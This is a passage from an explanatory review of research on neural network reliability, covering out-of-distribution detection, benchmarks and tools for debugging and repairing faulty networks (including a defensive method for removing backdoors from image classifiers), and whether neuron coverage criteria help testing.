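average of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)].

The left-hand average is the ordinary loss over training examples x with labels y. The right-hand average is over outliers x′, and it is smallest when the network gives all K labels the same probability. For the bicycle in the three-class example, this part of the loss is 4.0, but it would be 1.1 if the network gave each label a probability of one third.

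For CIFAR-10, the outliers were images collected from the web, excluding any that also appear in CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The outliers don't have to look like the unfamiliar images used in testing. For example, a network that reads house numbers learned to flag emojis after training with photographs of ordinary objects and scenes as outliers. But making outliers by adding noise to the training images did not work, because the network memorised the noise pattern.

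Liu and colleagues instead used outliers to train a model to give them different energy from the training data. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal result of this training is equivalent to a classifier that separates the training data from the chosen outliers. Whether the model also detects other unfamiliar inputs depends on how well that distinction generalizes to them.

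Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at recognising familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift. A roadside classifier trained this way might get better at flagging bicycles but worse at recognising buses in fog.

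### Modelling the training data directly

A generative model can learn the probability distribution of the training images without labels. Flagging images that it gives a low likelihood seems the most direct way to find unfamiliar ones. Normalizing flows are especially attractive for this because they can calculate an image's likelihood exactly.

Using a generative model's likelihoods to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. In 2018, researchers found that models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) shows that this would happen with one type of flow model whatever its weights were, and suggests that the models had captured low-level statistics of the images rather than their content.

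Part of the explanation is that the likelihood of an image is a density, and a region of high density can be so small that it contains almost no probability. Suppose a model treats each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph as an independent draw from a normal curve centred on mid-grey. The image with the highest density is plain grey, because every value is at the peak of its curve. Its density is about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical image drawn from the model. But the model will almost never produce an image close to plain grey, because there are far more ways for the values to vary than for all of them to stay near the middle.

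Real models are more complicated, but they also tend to assign higher likelihoods to simple images. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) shows how high density and low probability can occur together when data can vary in only a few directions. Its method combines the likelihood with an estimate of the number of such directions around an image, so an image with a high likelihood can still count as unfamiliar if that number is low. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) proposes a more recent remedy.

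A better model of the training data doesn't necessarily make a better detector either. Li, Lu and colleagues trained flows of several sizes on photographs of faces, and the ones that gave the faces higher likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

### How the methods compare

Most of these results come from the developers of the methods, who chose their own networks and test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same conditions. It kept the tuning images separate from the test images, which some earlier papers, including those on ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, had not done. It also left out datasets whose images had obvious artefacts that made them easy to detect.

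They divided unfamiliar images into "near" ones, which are hard to tell from the training data, and "far" ones, which are easier. For a CIFAR-10 network, photographs of other kinds of object are near, while digits and textures are far. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
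| ODIN | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH, which removes most of the weaker neuron outputs in a late layer before computing a score, was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis score was only slightly better than guessing on near images for ImageNet. None of the newer methods in the table beat maximum softmax probability by more than 0.02 on near images, so much of the progress reported since 2016 was on easy cases.

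Outlier exposure was the best method for near images on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.88. But its training outliers were similar to one of the near test sets, and several methods that used no outliers did better on far images. Generative detectors were not in the comparison because none had yet been shown to work on data as large as ImageNet.

The researchers then added images of familiar objects in altered conditions, such as blurred photographs, which a detector should accept. The AUROC of most methods on ImageNet's near images fell by more than 10%. A roadside detector with this weakness would raise many of its alarms on foggy days for vehicles that the network might have classified correctly.

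Many recent detectors use vision-language models such as CLIP, a network trained to match images with descriptions. CLIP turns a photograph and a phrase such as "a photo of a bus" into lists of numbers, and the more similar the lists, the better the match. It can classify images without further training, and a developer can add labels for things the system is not meant to handle.

MM-OOD, the system that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Vision Also You Need*, gets these extra labels from a language model that can also read images. To find near outliers, it shows the model a typical image of each class and asks for classes that could be confused with it. To find far ones, it asks for an unrelated class, has an image generator draw an example, and shows the drawing to the model to prompt more suggestions. CLIP then compares each input with all the labels, and the score is

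S(x) = (highest probability of a familiar label) − 0.25 × (highest probability of an outlier label).

When the familiar classes were birds, cars, food or pets and the far outliers were other kinds of image, the search for outlier labels gave an average AUROC of 0.9956. Using only the highest match between the image and a familiar label gave 0.9954, and the energy score gave 0.9947. Most of the performance therefore came from CLIP, and the search added very little in these tests.

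Detectors do much worse on harder images. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 modern networks on ImageNet and several unfamiliar datasets. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors based on last-layer scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. They argue that such detectors address the wrong question, since a network can assign a label with high confidence to a kind of input it was never trained on. Larger networks trained on more data do better, but the improvement is slow. A simple classifier built on DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from the internet, still had an AUROC below 0.95 on a difficult dataset, even though it was trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images.

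### What an alarm is worth

AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 roadside photographs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the familiar ones:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are right. A better score would not help much at this threshold. Even if the detector caught all 100 unfamiliar photographs, 495 of its 595 alarms would still be false. To make most alarms right, the developer would have to flag far fewer familiar photographs. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of them and still caught half of the unfamiliar ones, about 50 of 60 alarms would be right. It would miss the other 50 unfamiliar photographs.

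Benchmarks can hide this problem because unfamiliar inputs are much more common in them than in use. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one unfamiliar input for every five familiar ones. At that ratio, 76% of the alarms from a detector with the same 80% and 5% rates would be correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already warned that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. They also reported AUPR, which accounts for the share of alarms that are correct, but an AUPR score applies only to the mix of inputs in the test.

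The detector is still useful if false alarms do little harm. Only about 0.2% of the 9,425 photographs that pass are unfamiliar, compared with 1% of the full set. A city that counts traffic could pay someone to look at the 575 flagged photographs, but a car that braked at every alarm would stop 495 times for things its network had been trained to recognise.

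## Can debugging tools find and repair real faults?

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can usually trace it to particular lines of code and solve the problem by correcting them. Supporters and doubters of debugging disagree about how far this holds for neural networks. The swapped colour channels in the roadside classifier can be traced to the routine that loads the photographs. But suppose the program has no mistake and the network still misclassifies half the motorcycles. The developer might improve it by lowering the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights), training for longer, adding a layer or collecting more photographs of motorcycles. If several of these changes would work, it is hard to say which one corrects the fault.

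Researchers test debugging tools on benchmarks, which are collections of faults with known fixes. The results are a poor guide to how well a tool works in practice if the benchmark's faults differ from those that developers encounter.

### How realistic the benchmarks are

Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 490 faults from five public benchmarks. They set aside 185, for example because a link was dead, a user had only asked how to do something, or the "faulty" and "fixed" programs were identical. They compared the other 305 with their sources, mostly questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and checked four conditions:

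- the faulty program matches the one in the source;
- the fix matches the one in the source;
- the training data are the data that the source describes;
- the training data are realistic, which rules out random numbers, for example.

Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four criteria. The researchers then tried to reproduce 90 faults by running each faulty and fixed program 20 times, and succeeded with 49 (54%). If a fault lowered performance without causing a crash, they required the worst run of the fixed program to be at least as good as the best run of the faulty one.

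| Benchmark | Eligible faults | Program and fix both match | All four conditions met | Reproduced / attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 16 | 4 | 0 / 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 13 | 11 | 6 / 11 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 6 | 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Defects4ML | 68 | 48 | 29 | 12 / 29 |
| SFData | 142 | 44 | 1 | 29 / 44 |
| Total | 305 | 127 | 47 | 49 / 90 |

SFData affects both the share of faults that count as realistic and the share that were reproduced. Some of its programs try to combine arrays of incompatible dimensions, a mistake that depends little on whether the data are realistic. The researchers therefore ignored the two conditions on data when they chose which SFData faults to reproduce. By that more lenient standard, 90 of the 305 faults (30%) would count as realistic. Including SFData raises the reproduction rate, which is only 43% (20 of 46 faults) without it.

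Some mismatches between a reproduced fault and the original change the problem that a tool has to solve. One Stack Overflow user had a network that predicted the toxicity of chemicals and gave zero whenever the right answer was negative, because the ReLU function in its last layer replaces negative numbers with zero. DeepLocalize took the list of right answers that the user had posted to illustrate the problem, split it into eight columns and trained the network on that instead of the user's data.

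Another user's network for reading handwritten digits was right only 10% of the time. Because of a typo, the user had rescaled the training labels instead of the test data. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%. The fixed version in DeepFD's benchmark also changes two activation functions (the functions that neurons apply to their summed inputs) and the batch size (the number of examples used for each adjustment to the network). The accepted answer did not include these changes.

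About 84% of the eligible faults came from Stack Overflow, where people often post only part of a program and leave out the data. Benchmark developers have to fill these gaps. The DeepLocalize, DeepFD and SFData benchmarks come from researchers who used them to evaluate their own tools, and who could have filled the gaps in ways that favored those tools, even unintentionally.

### Four tools on 22 faulty models

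*An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared DeepFD, NeuraLint, UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis (a successor to DeepLocalize) on 22 faulty models. Nine had faults from DeepFD's benchmark that earlier work had reproduced. Researchers had seeded the faults in the other 13 by making one setting in a working program worse.

Each tool was scored on recall, the share of the known faults that it listed, and precision, the share of its listed faults that were correct. One model had four known faults: an unsuitable learning rate, length of training, loss function and activation function. DeepFD listed the learning rate, the length of training and the optimizer, so it found two of the four faults (a recall of 0.5), and two of its three suggestions were correct (a precision of 0.67).

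DeepFD had the highest average recall, at 0.31, followed by NeuraLint (0.22), UMLAUT (0.21) and DeepDiagnosis (0.15). No tool had an average precision above 0.23.

Even DeepFD's recall may come in large part from guessing. It can report only five types of fault, and it usually listed three or four of them for a seeded fault. Nine of the seeded faults were of these types, and DeepFD listed the right type for four. Picking the same number of types at random would have found the right type for 5.4 of the nine on average.

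UMLAUT recommended a softmax function in the last layer for 20 of the 22 models, but 73% of those models already had one. DeepDiagnosis made the same recommendation for 15 models, and 67% of them already had one. Humbatova and colleagues removed these mistaken suggestions before calculating the scores, so the precision figures understate how much bad advice a developer would see.

The nine real faults are also less realistic than they seemed. The later audit accepted only two faults from DeepFD's whole benchmark, so at least seven of the nine failed it. DeepFD's only perfect score on a real fault was for a network whose training examples consisted entirely of ones or entirely of zeros. Another of the nine is the digit reader with the typing mistake. None of the four tools identified its data preparation as faulty, although this fault is the set's clearest case of a wrong answer with a single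 cause in the code.

### When many fixes work

A tool might suggest a change that differs from the known fix but works just as well. To allow for this, Humbatova and colleagues used neutrality analysis, which searches for other fixes:

1. Train the faulty model ten times and average its accuracy.
2. Create new versions that each differ in one setting, for example with ten times the learning rate or one layer fewer, and train each of them ten times.
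3. Record a version as a fix if it does at least as well as the known fix.
4. Keep the five best versions that do at least as well as the model they came from, and repeat from step 2 with each of them.

The search ran until it had tried every version or 48 hours had passed. It found an average of 69 other fixes for each seeded fault and 28 for each real one, but none for four of the models. The researchers then compared each tool's list with all the fixes and used the recall for the best match. DeepFD's average recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61 and NeuraLint's from 0.22 to 0.39, while UMLAUT's rose by only 0.04 and DeepDiagnosis's by 0.05.

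Giving a tool credit for advice that would have worked is reasonable, but taking the best match can only raise recall, and a long list of fixes makes a lucky match more likely. For one digit classifier with unsuitable starting weights, DeepFD had listed four types of fault, all wrong. After the search found 240 other fixes, DeepFD's recall rose from 0 to 0.67. The comparison did not include randomly chosen lists, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from luck.

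Researchers put exactly one fault into each seeded model, yet dozens of other changes often made up for it. This supports the doubters, because a developer who sees only the model's poor accuracy could find a change that helps without learning what went wrong.

### Language models as debuggers

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, gave the same 22 programs to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked it to list possible faults. Its recall was far higher than that of the specialised tools:

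| Tool | Precision, known fix | Recall, known fix | Recall, all fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DeepFD | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| NeuraLint | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 listed every seeded fault in all ten attempts. It took about 15 seconds per program, compared with more than four minutes for DeepFD. Its answers contained six or seven points on average, so a developer would still have to work out which ones mattered.

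The real faults may have been in GPT-4's training data, because they come from public forum posts. Kim and colleagues point out that the seeded faults can't have been. But the seeded programs used standard datasets, and GPT-4 could have recognised an unusual setting by comparison with the many similar programs online.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo to repair 30 faulty programs by choosing new settings. They measured each repair by its improvement rate,

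(M_repaired − M_faulty) / (M_known − M_faulty),

where M is the model's accuracy and M_known is its accuracy with the known fix. For example, one faulty news classifier had an accuracy of 0.52, and the known fix raised this to 0.82. GPT-4's repair reached 0.81, an improvement rate of 0.29 / 0.30, or 0.97. Choosing settings at random and keeping the best reached 0.75, a rate of 0.77. AutoTrainer, a tool that detects training problems and tries a fixed list of remedies, reached only 0.56, a rate of 0.13.

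Across all the faults, the median improvement rate was 1.0 for GPT-4, 0.55 for random search and 0.18 for AutoTrainer. Random search did as well as or better than two advanced methods for choosing settings. Because AutoTrainer did worse than random search, these results don't show that its diagnosis helps.

GPT-4's repairs may not have depended on a diagnosis either. The seven versions of the news classifier had different faults, but GPT-4's repairs gave all of them an accuracy of 0.81. In an early trial, pointing out the faulty settings made little difference to the repairs. For seeded faults, the language models' repairs included on average only 18% of the types of change in the known fix. The models probably replaced the old settings with ones that generally suit the dataset. This is useful to a developer, but it is closer to redesigning the network than to finding the fault.

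The repair methods in this comparison could change only settings, so they couldn't correct faults elsewhere in the program. The digit reader with the typing mistake stayed at 10% accuracy after every language model's repair, whereas the known fix gave 99%. These language models are now several generations old, and a current one that could edit the whole program might well find the mistake.

### Repairing the weights

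Program repair changes the code or settings and then trains a new network, while weight repair changes an already trained network directly. You et al. divide weight repair methods by whether they retrain the whole network, change particular layers or change particular neurons.

The small sensor network from the section on testing shows how these methods differ. It should raise an alarm when its readings a and b are more than 0.2 apart. Its score, h₁ + h₂ − 0.5h₃, wrongly subtracts half of h₃, so it raises no alarm for readings of 1.0 and 0.7, where h₃ is 0.7.

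HUDD is a retraining method that groups failures in which the network's internal neurons contributed to the answer in similar amounts. It then selects more examples that resemble each group and retrains the network on them. For the sensor network, the selected examples would be pairs of high readings that differ by a little more than 0.2. Training on them should move the weight of h₃ from −0.5 towards zero.

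REASSURE works on layers and relies on a property of ReLU networks. As long as the same neurons are active, the output is a linear function of the inputs. When a is larger than b and their sum is above 1, the sensor network's score is

(a − b) − 0.5(a + b − 1).

REASSURE adds a small patch network that corrects the output in this region, and a support network that confines the correction to it. It chooses the patch using linear programming, a standard optimisation method. A patch equal to 0.5(a + b − 1) would make the score a − b, which is right for every pair of readings in the region. But the alarm would still fail for readings of 0.7 and 1.0, where b is larger than a, because they are in a different region.

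Arachne looks for individual weights that affect wrong answers more than right ones, then searches for better values for them. In the failing case, a small change to the weight of h₃ changes the score by 0.7 times that amount. In the three earlier tests, which the network passed, the average is only 0.13 times, so this weight stands out. Changing it to either 0 or 1 would give the right answer on all four inputs, but 0 would correct the network completely, while 1 would make it raise a false alarm when both readings are 0.9. A search using only the four inputs couldn't determine which value was better.

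### Sixteen repair methods compared

You and colleagues tested 16 methods on five image datasets, with one set of images for making repairs and another for the final test. Some earlier studies had used test images to make the repairs, which can make a method look better than it is. The results for the three kinds of method were:

| Kind of method | Average relative change in accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Test images newly wrong |
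|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.17% | 14.8% | 1.94% |
| Layer | −0.50% | 6.0% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | −1.01% | 7.3% | 1.72% |

The figures for retraining make it look somewhat better than it was, because You and colleagues reported no scores for the five cases in which a method lowered accuracy by more than 10%. All five involved retraining methods.

A repair can change many of a network's predictions while barely changing its accuracy. One network misclassified about 3,450 of the 10,000 test images in a dataset called CIFAR-10S. Editable Training, a retraining method, corrected 36% of these errors (roughly 1,260) but caused about 1,240 new ones. A city that had learned where its roadside classifier tended to fail would have to learn this again after such a repair.

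Other methods caused few new errors but also corrected few existing ones. GenMuNN, a neuron method, caused almost no new errors but corrected nothing on four of the five datasets. Of the 63 combinations of method and dataset with usable results, only 11 corrected more than 5% of wrong answers without lowering accuracy, and ten of those involved retraining.

The repairs also affected other properties. HUDD raised accuracy on CIFAR-10S by about 5% but made the networks easier to attack on all five datasets. The layer method 3M-DNN increased a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44% on photographs of faces. No method was among the best at correcting errors while also preserving accuracy, robustness, fairness and previously correct answers.

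Larger networks were harder to repair. Apricot, another retraining method, corrected more than 70% of the errors of a small digit classifier but only 2.6% on CIFAR-10S. On ImageNet, it was one of the methods that lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of debugging can reply that many of these tests concern poor choices rather than mistakes. A learning rate that is too high doesn't break any rule, and a developer can compensate for it in several ways, but calling an update step that doesn't update the model is plainly a mistake. TrainCheck has succeeded in finding such broken rules, which is good evidence that faults in the training program often have a cause that a tool can locate. This doesn't show that the same is true when a correct program trains a network badly.

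The case for repairing trained networks is that their errors often depend on a small number of neurons. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a repair tool based on this idea. One of its uses is to remove backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a hidden pattern to some training images, so that the network gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the pattern appears.

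SHARPEN takes an image with the pattern and estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer in the faulty network and in a clean one. It ranks the layers by how much these contributions differ, then picks the neurons with the largest differences in the top-ranked layers. It searches for better values for only those neurons, testing many combinations and learning which changes work well together. On a score that combines repair success with remaining accuracy, SHARPEN beat the best earlier methods by up to 10.56% for backdoors, 5.78% for adversarial examples and 11.82% for unfairness. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%.

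A backdoor is a favourable case for debugging tools, because someone planted it and it has one definite trigger. Errors on motorcycles may involve far more of the network. The comparison also requires a clean version of the network, which a developer could often use instead of repairing the faulty one.

A method by You and colleagues limits the side effects of repair by combining the answers of the original and repaired networks. In trials on five repaired networks, it reduced the damage to fairness, robustness and previously correct answers. The system must run two networks for each input, and the researchers acknowledge that the method reduces the side effects without explaining why they occur.

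### What a convincing benchmark would need

Jahangirova and colleagues recommend using a forum post only if it includes the whole program, identifies the data and has an accepted answer with a precise fix. They also recommend packaging each fault with the software versions it needs, since 19 of their 90 attempts to reproduce faults failed because of outdated software. Many faults are never posted on a forum, so the researchers suggest recording developers as they work, although this would be expensive. The faults should also come from a wider range of systems, since 52 of the 90 benchmark faults that used well-known public datasets used the same collection of handwritten digits.

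Seeded faults take less effort to produce, and researchers can put them into larger and more varied networks. But the tool that seeded the faults in these comparisons could recreate only 20% of the benchmark faults. It makes one change at a time, whereas 38% of the benchmark faults combine several.

The scoring also needs to give credit for every fix that works and compare each tool with random guessing. A fair test would include programs without faults, too. All 22 models in the comparison by Humbatova and colleagues were faulty, so it could not penalize tools for reporting faults in correct programs.

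## Does higher test coverage mean more faults found?

Coverage-guided testing is based on the assumption that, of two test sets of the same size, the one with higher coverage will expose more faults. If so, coverage should correlate positively with the number of failures across many test sets, and a search that raises coverage should find more failures than one that ignores it.

Even for ordinary software, it is not settled whether higher test coverage means more faults found. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) treats the link between code coverage and software quality as well established, while *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites research that found no such link. The effect of coverage is hard to isolate because a larger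 set of tests usually has higher coverage and also finds more faults. *Revisiting the relationship between fault detection, test adequacy criteria, and test set size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) describes "substantial confusion" about whether and how experiments should control for size.

### The first doubts

Early evidence on neural networks had the same problem, because the DeepGauge experiment doubled the number of tests by adding adversarial examples. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, tried a similar experiment with a control. Their first 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs covered 58.5% of the sections counted by k-multisection neuron coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs raised it to 64.5%.

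*DeepHunter* (2018) generated tests using one version of a network, then measured the accuracy of two other versions on them. The version with higher accuracy on these tests was usually the better one. This suggests that the tests were informative, but it doesn't establish that coverage made them so.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) suggested that coverage-guided tools had found failures because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they raised coverage. Coverage criteria divide a network's possible behaviour into many small regions. In preliminary experiments, adversarial examples turned up throughout these regions, while ordinary inputs were sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial examples would therefore find them whether or not it also raised coverage. DeepXplore's results fit this explanation, since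 adding the coverage term to its search had reduced the number of disagreements it found.

Coverage was also only weakly correlated with robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 between neuron coverage and a score that estimates how large a change a network can withstand.

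### Raising coverage on purpose

Standard attacks hardly change neuron coverage, so Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two of them to raise it. The modified attacks looked for a change δ to the image x that would cause a wrong answer while also keeping this term small:

λ × Σₗ div(outₗ(x + δ), U).

Here outₗ is the list of neuron outputs in layer l, U is a uniform distribution, and div measures how far the outputs are from U. The term is smallest when all the neurons in a layer are equally active, so minimizing it tends to make inactive neurons active. A larger λ gives the term more weight.

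The researchers varied λ and other settings to produce 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks. They calculated 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attacks' success rate, one for each combination of network, attack and activation threshold. Only two were strongly positive, both for the same small network that classifies digits, and 33 were negative.

The images also tended to become less natural as coverage rose. Of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness, 44 were negative and one was strongly positive. Some labels activate more neurons than others, and raising coverage made the network predict those labels more often.

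On average, the attacks succeeded 65% of the time without the extra term and 35% at the largest λ. A search with two aims usually achieves less of each, so some of this drop might have occurred with any second aim. Most of the correlations with attack success were weak. The results are better evidence that neuron coverage is an unreliable target than that high coverage is itself harmful. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless.

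Yan, Tao and colleagues tested whether coverage helps to improve a network, as developers improve ordinary software by fixing the bugs that new tests expose. In each of ten rounds, they chose the 250 adversarial examples that raised coverage most, added them to the training data and retrained the network. Coverage rose, but the networks did not become steadily more robust. All correlations between coverage criteria and measures of robustness were between -0.4 and 0.4.

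They also found that coverage-guided tools usually changed images more visibly than gradient-based attacks such as PGD. Retraining on images from one kind of tool gave little protection against the other. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended the comparison and confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones.

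### Sets of the same size

Chen, Yan and colleagues tested the assumption most directly, keeping the number of tests fixed. They used nine combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, driving and speech. For each combination and method of attack, they made 500 sets of 1,000 inputs, with a randomly chosen share of adversarial inputs in each set. They calculated the Spearman correlation between coverage and that share, which is 1 if the two always rank the sets in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

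There were 29 settings for most criteria and 25 for the distance version of surprise coverage, which works only for classifiers. The table counts the settings in which the correlation was at least moderate:

| Criterion | 0.4 or higher | −0.4 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 | 2 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 2 | 8 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 1 | 7 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 3 | 1 |
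| Strong neuron activation coverage | 5 | 1 |
| Surprise coverage (density) | 13 | 0 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 5 | 5 |

A tester who used top-k or k-multisection coverage to choose between two test sets would have picked the one with fewer adversarial inputs too often for chance to explain. For one driving network, the correlation between k-multisection coverage and the number of adversarial inputs was −0.99.

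The density version of surprise coverage had much higher correlations, about 0.91 on handwritten digits and up to 0.99 on driving images. But these correlations depend heavily on the maximum surprise that the tester sets. When the researchers lowered this maximum to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlations for digits fell to between −0.23 and 0.08. For one CIFAR-10 network, they fell from a range of 0.54 to 0.71 to about −0.85. Nobody had published guidance on how to choose the maximum, so a tester couldn't know which result to expect.

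### Neural Coverage

The older criteria mostly measure neurons one at a time and record only whether an output falls in a certain range. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that a good criterion should meet eight requirements. It should describe neurons' exact outputs, the correlations between neurons, and the shape and density of each layer's output distribution. It should also be able to use knowledge from the training data, run efficiently on GPUs, update with little computation as new tests arrive, and have no settings for the tester to choose.

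Their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), was the only one in their comparison to meet all eight, which is not surprising since they designed it to do so. For a layer with m neurons, it is

NLCₗ = (1 / m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. The covariance, cov(nᵢ, nⱼ), is positive if two neurons' outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its outputs are spread.

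In the sensor network example, a tester using neuron coverage would have no reason to add the input that made the alarm fail. NLC for the first three tests is 0.034, and adding the failing input raises it to 0.037, so a tester using NLC would keep that input.

NLC did better than earlier criteria in its designers' experiments, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that it isn't a proper coverage criterion. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had earlier helped to invent surprise coverage, a rival. Coverage should never fall when a tester adds a test, because the new test can't undo what earlier tests covered, but NLC can fall. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

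Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs 5 and −5 come first, the score is 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two are added. If the other two come first, it reaches 100 and stays there.

Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times to measure how much input order affects the NLC score. The highest and lowest scores differed by at most 4.2% on CIFAR-10 but by 7.5% to 10.4% on ImageNet. They also found that a network's last layer contributed more than 89% of its score, so NLC hardly reflects the other layers. Because the score has no maximum, testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

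Yuan and colleagues supported NLC partly by showing that it ranked certain sets of tests in the order they had decided beforehand was right. For example, they assumed that 10,000 real images should score higher than images made by adding noise to only 100 of them. But Kim and colleagues showed that 100 well-chosen images can produce nearly the same pattern of neuron activity as the full set.

Yuan and colleagues also assumed that ordinary test images should score higher than slightly attacked images that the network still labels as before. To check this, Kim and colleagues trained 101 networks with seeded faults. The ordinary images exposed 44 of the faults, and the attacked images exposed 46. The difference is tiny, but it shows that the assumed order can be wrong.

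Despite these objections, Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could still be useful for guiding a search for new tests, and they consider the original experiment on that use properly designed.

### Coverage in language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria, including NLC, on transformer language models with up to 7 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models have. For tasks such as sorting news stories, the researchers took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each, one with random noise that left the model's answer unchanged and one with an adversarial change that made the answer wrong. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" in a question did not change the model's answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrongly classify two questions as equivalent.

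If coverage responds to errors, the adversarial texts should raise it much more than the noisy ones. On average they raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more (Ren and colleagues report 0.32% in most places and 0.28% in one). In models that use only the decoder half of the transformer, for instance, noisy texts raised neuron boundary coverage by 21.6 points and adversarial texts by 22.1. Almost all of the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not the model got them wrong. Adding adversarial texts often lowered coverage as measured by the original version of NLC.

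Coverage was much better at measuring variety. The researchers replaced the 5,000 texts with slight variations on a small number of them, and made a larger set in the same way. They expected the original texts to have the highest coverage and the smaller set of variations the lowest. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 combinations of model and criterion for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. NLC accounted for many of the exceptions. The experiment follows Yuan and colleagues' design, so Kim and colleagues' objection to deciding the right order in advance also applies.

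Another comparison measured coverage for texts from two classes, the same number of texts from one class, and half as many. Coverage decreased in that order, as expected, in 30 of 33 cases. The difference between the last two groups is weak evidence, because for most criteria adding tests can't lower coverage.

Finally, Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer that altered texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Each version of the fuzzer generated 10,000 texts:

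| Guidance | Adversarial texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | 15.89% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 16.04% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 | 18.15% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 18.01% |
| All three | 2,045 | 20.45% |

The gain from combining all three criteria is 4.56 percentage points, the figure in the paper's abstract. The 3.35% in the introduction doesn't match any of these results. Neuron coverage alone added only 15 adversarial texts, which could easily be due to chance.

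The larger gains are the best evidence here that coverage can help a search. But the guided versions could alter a text again if it had raised coverage, while the random version altered only the original texts. Repeated changes take a text further from its original, which may itself make a wrong answer more likely. A fairer comparison would have let the random version alter the same number of texts again.

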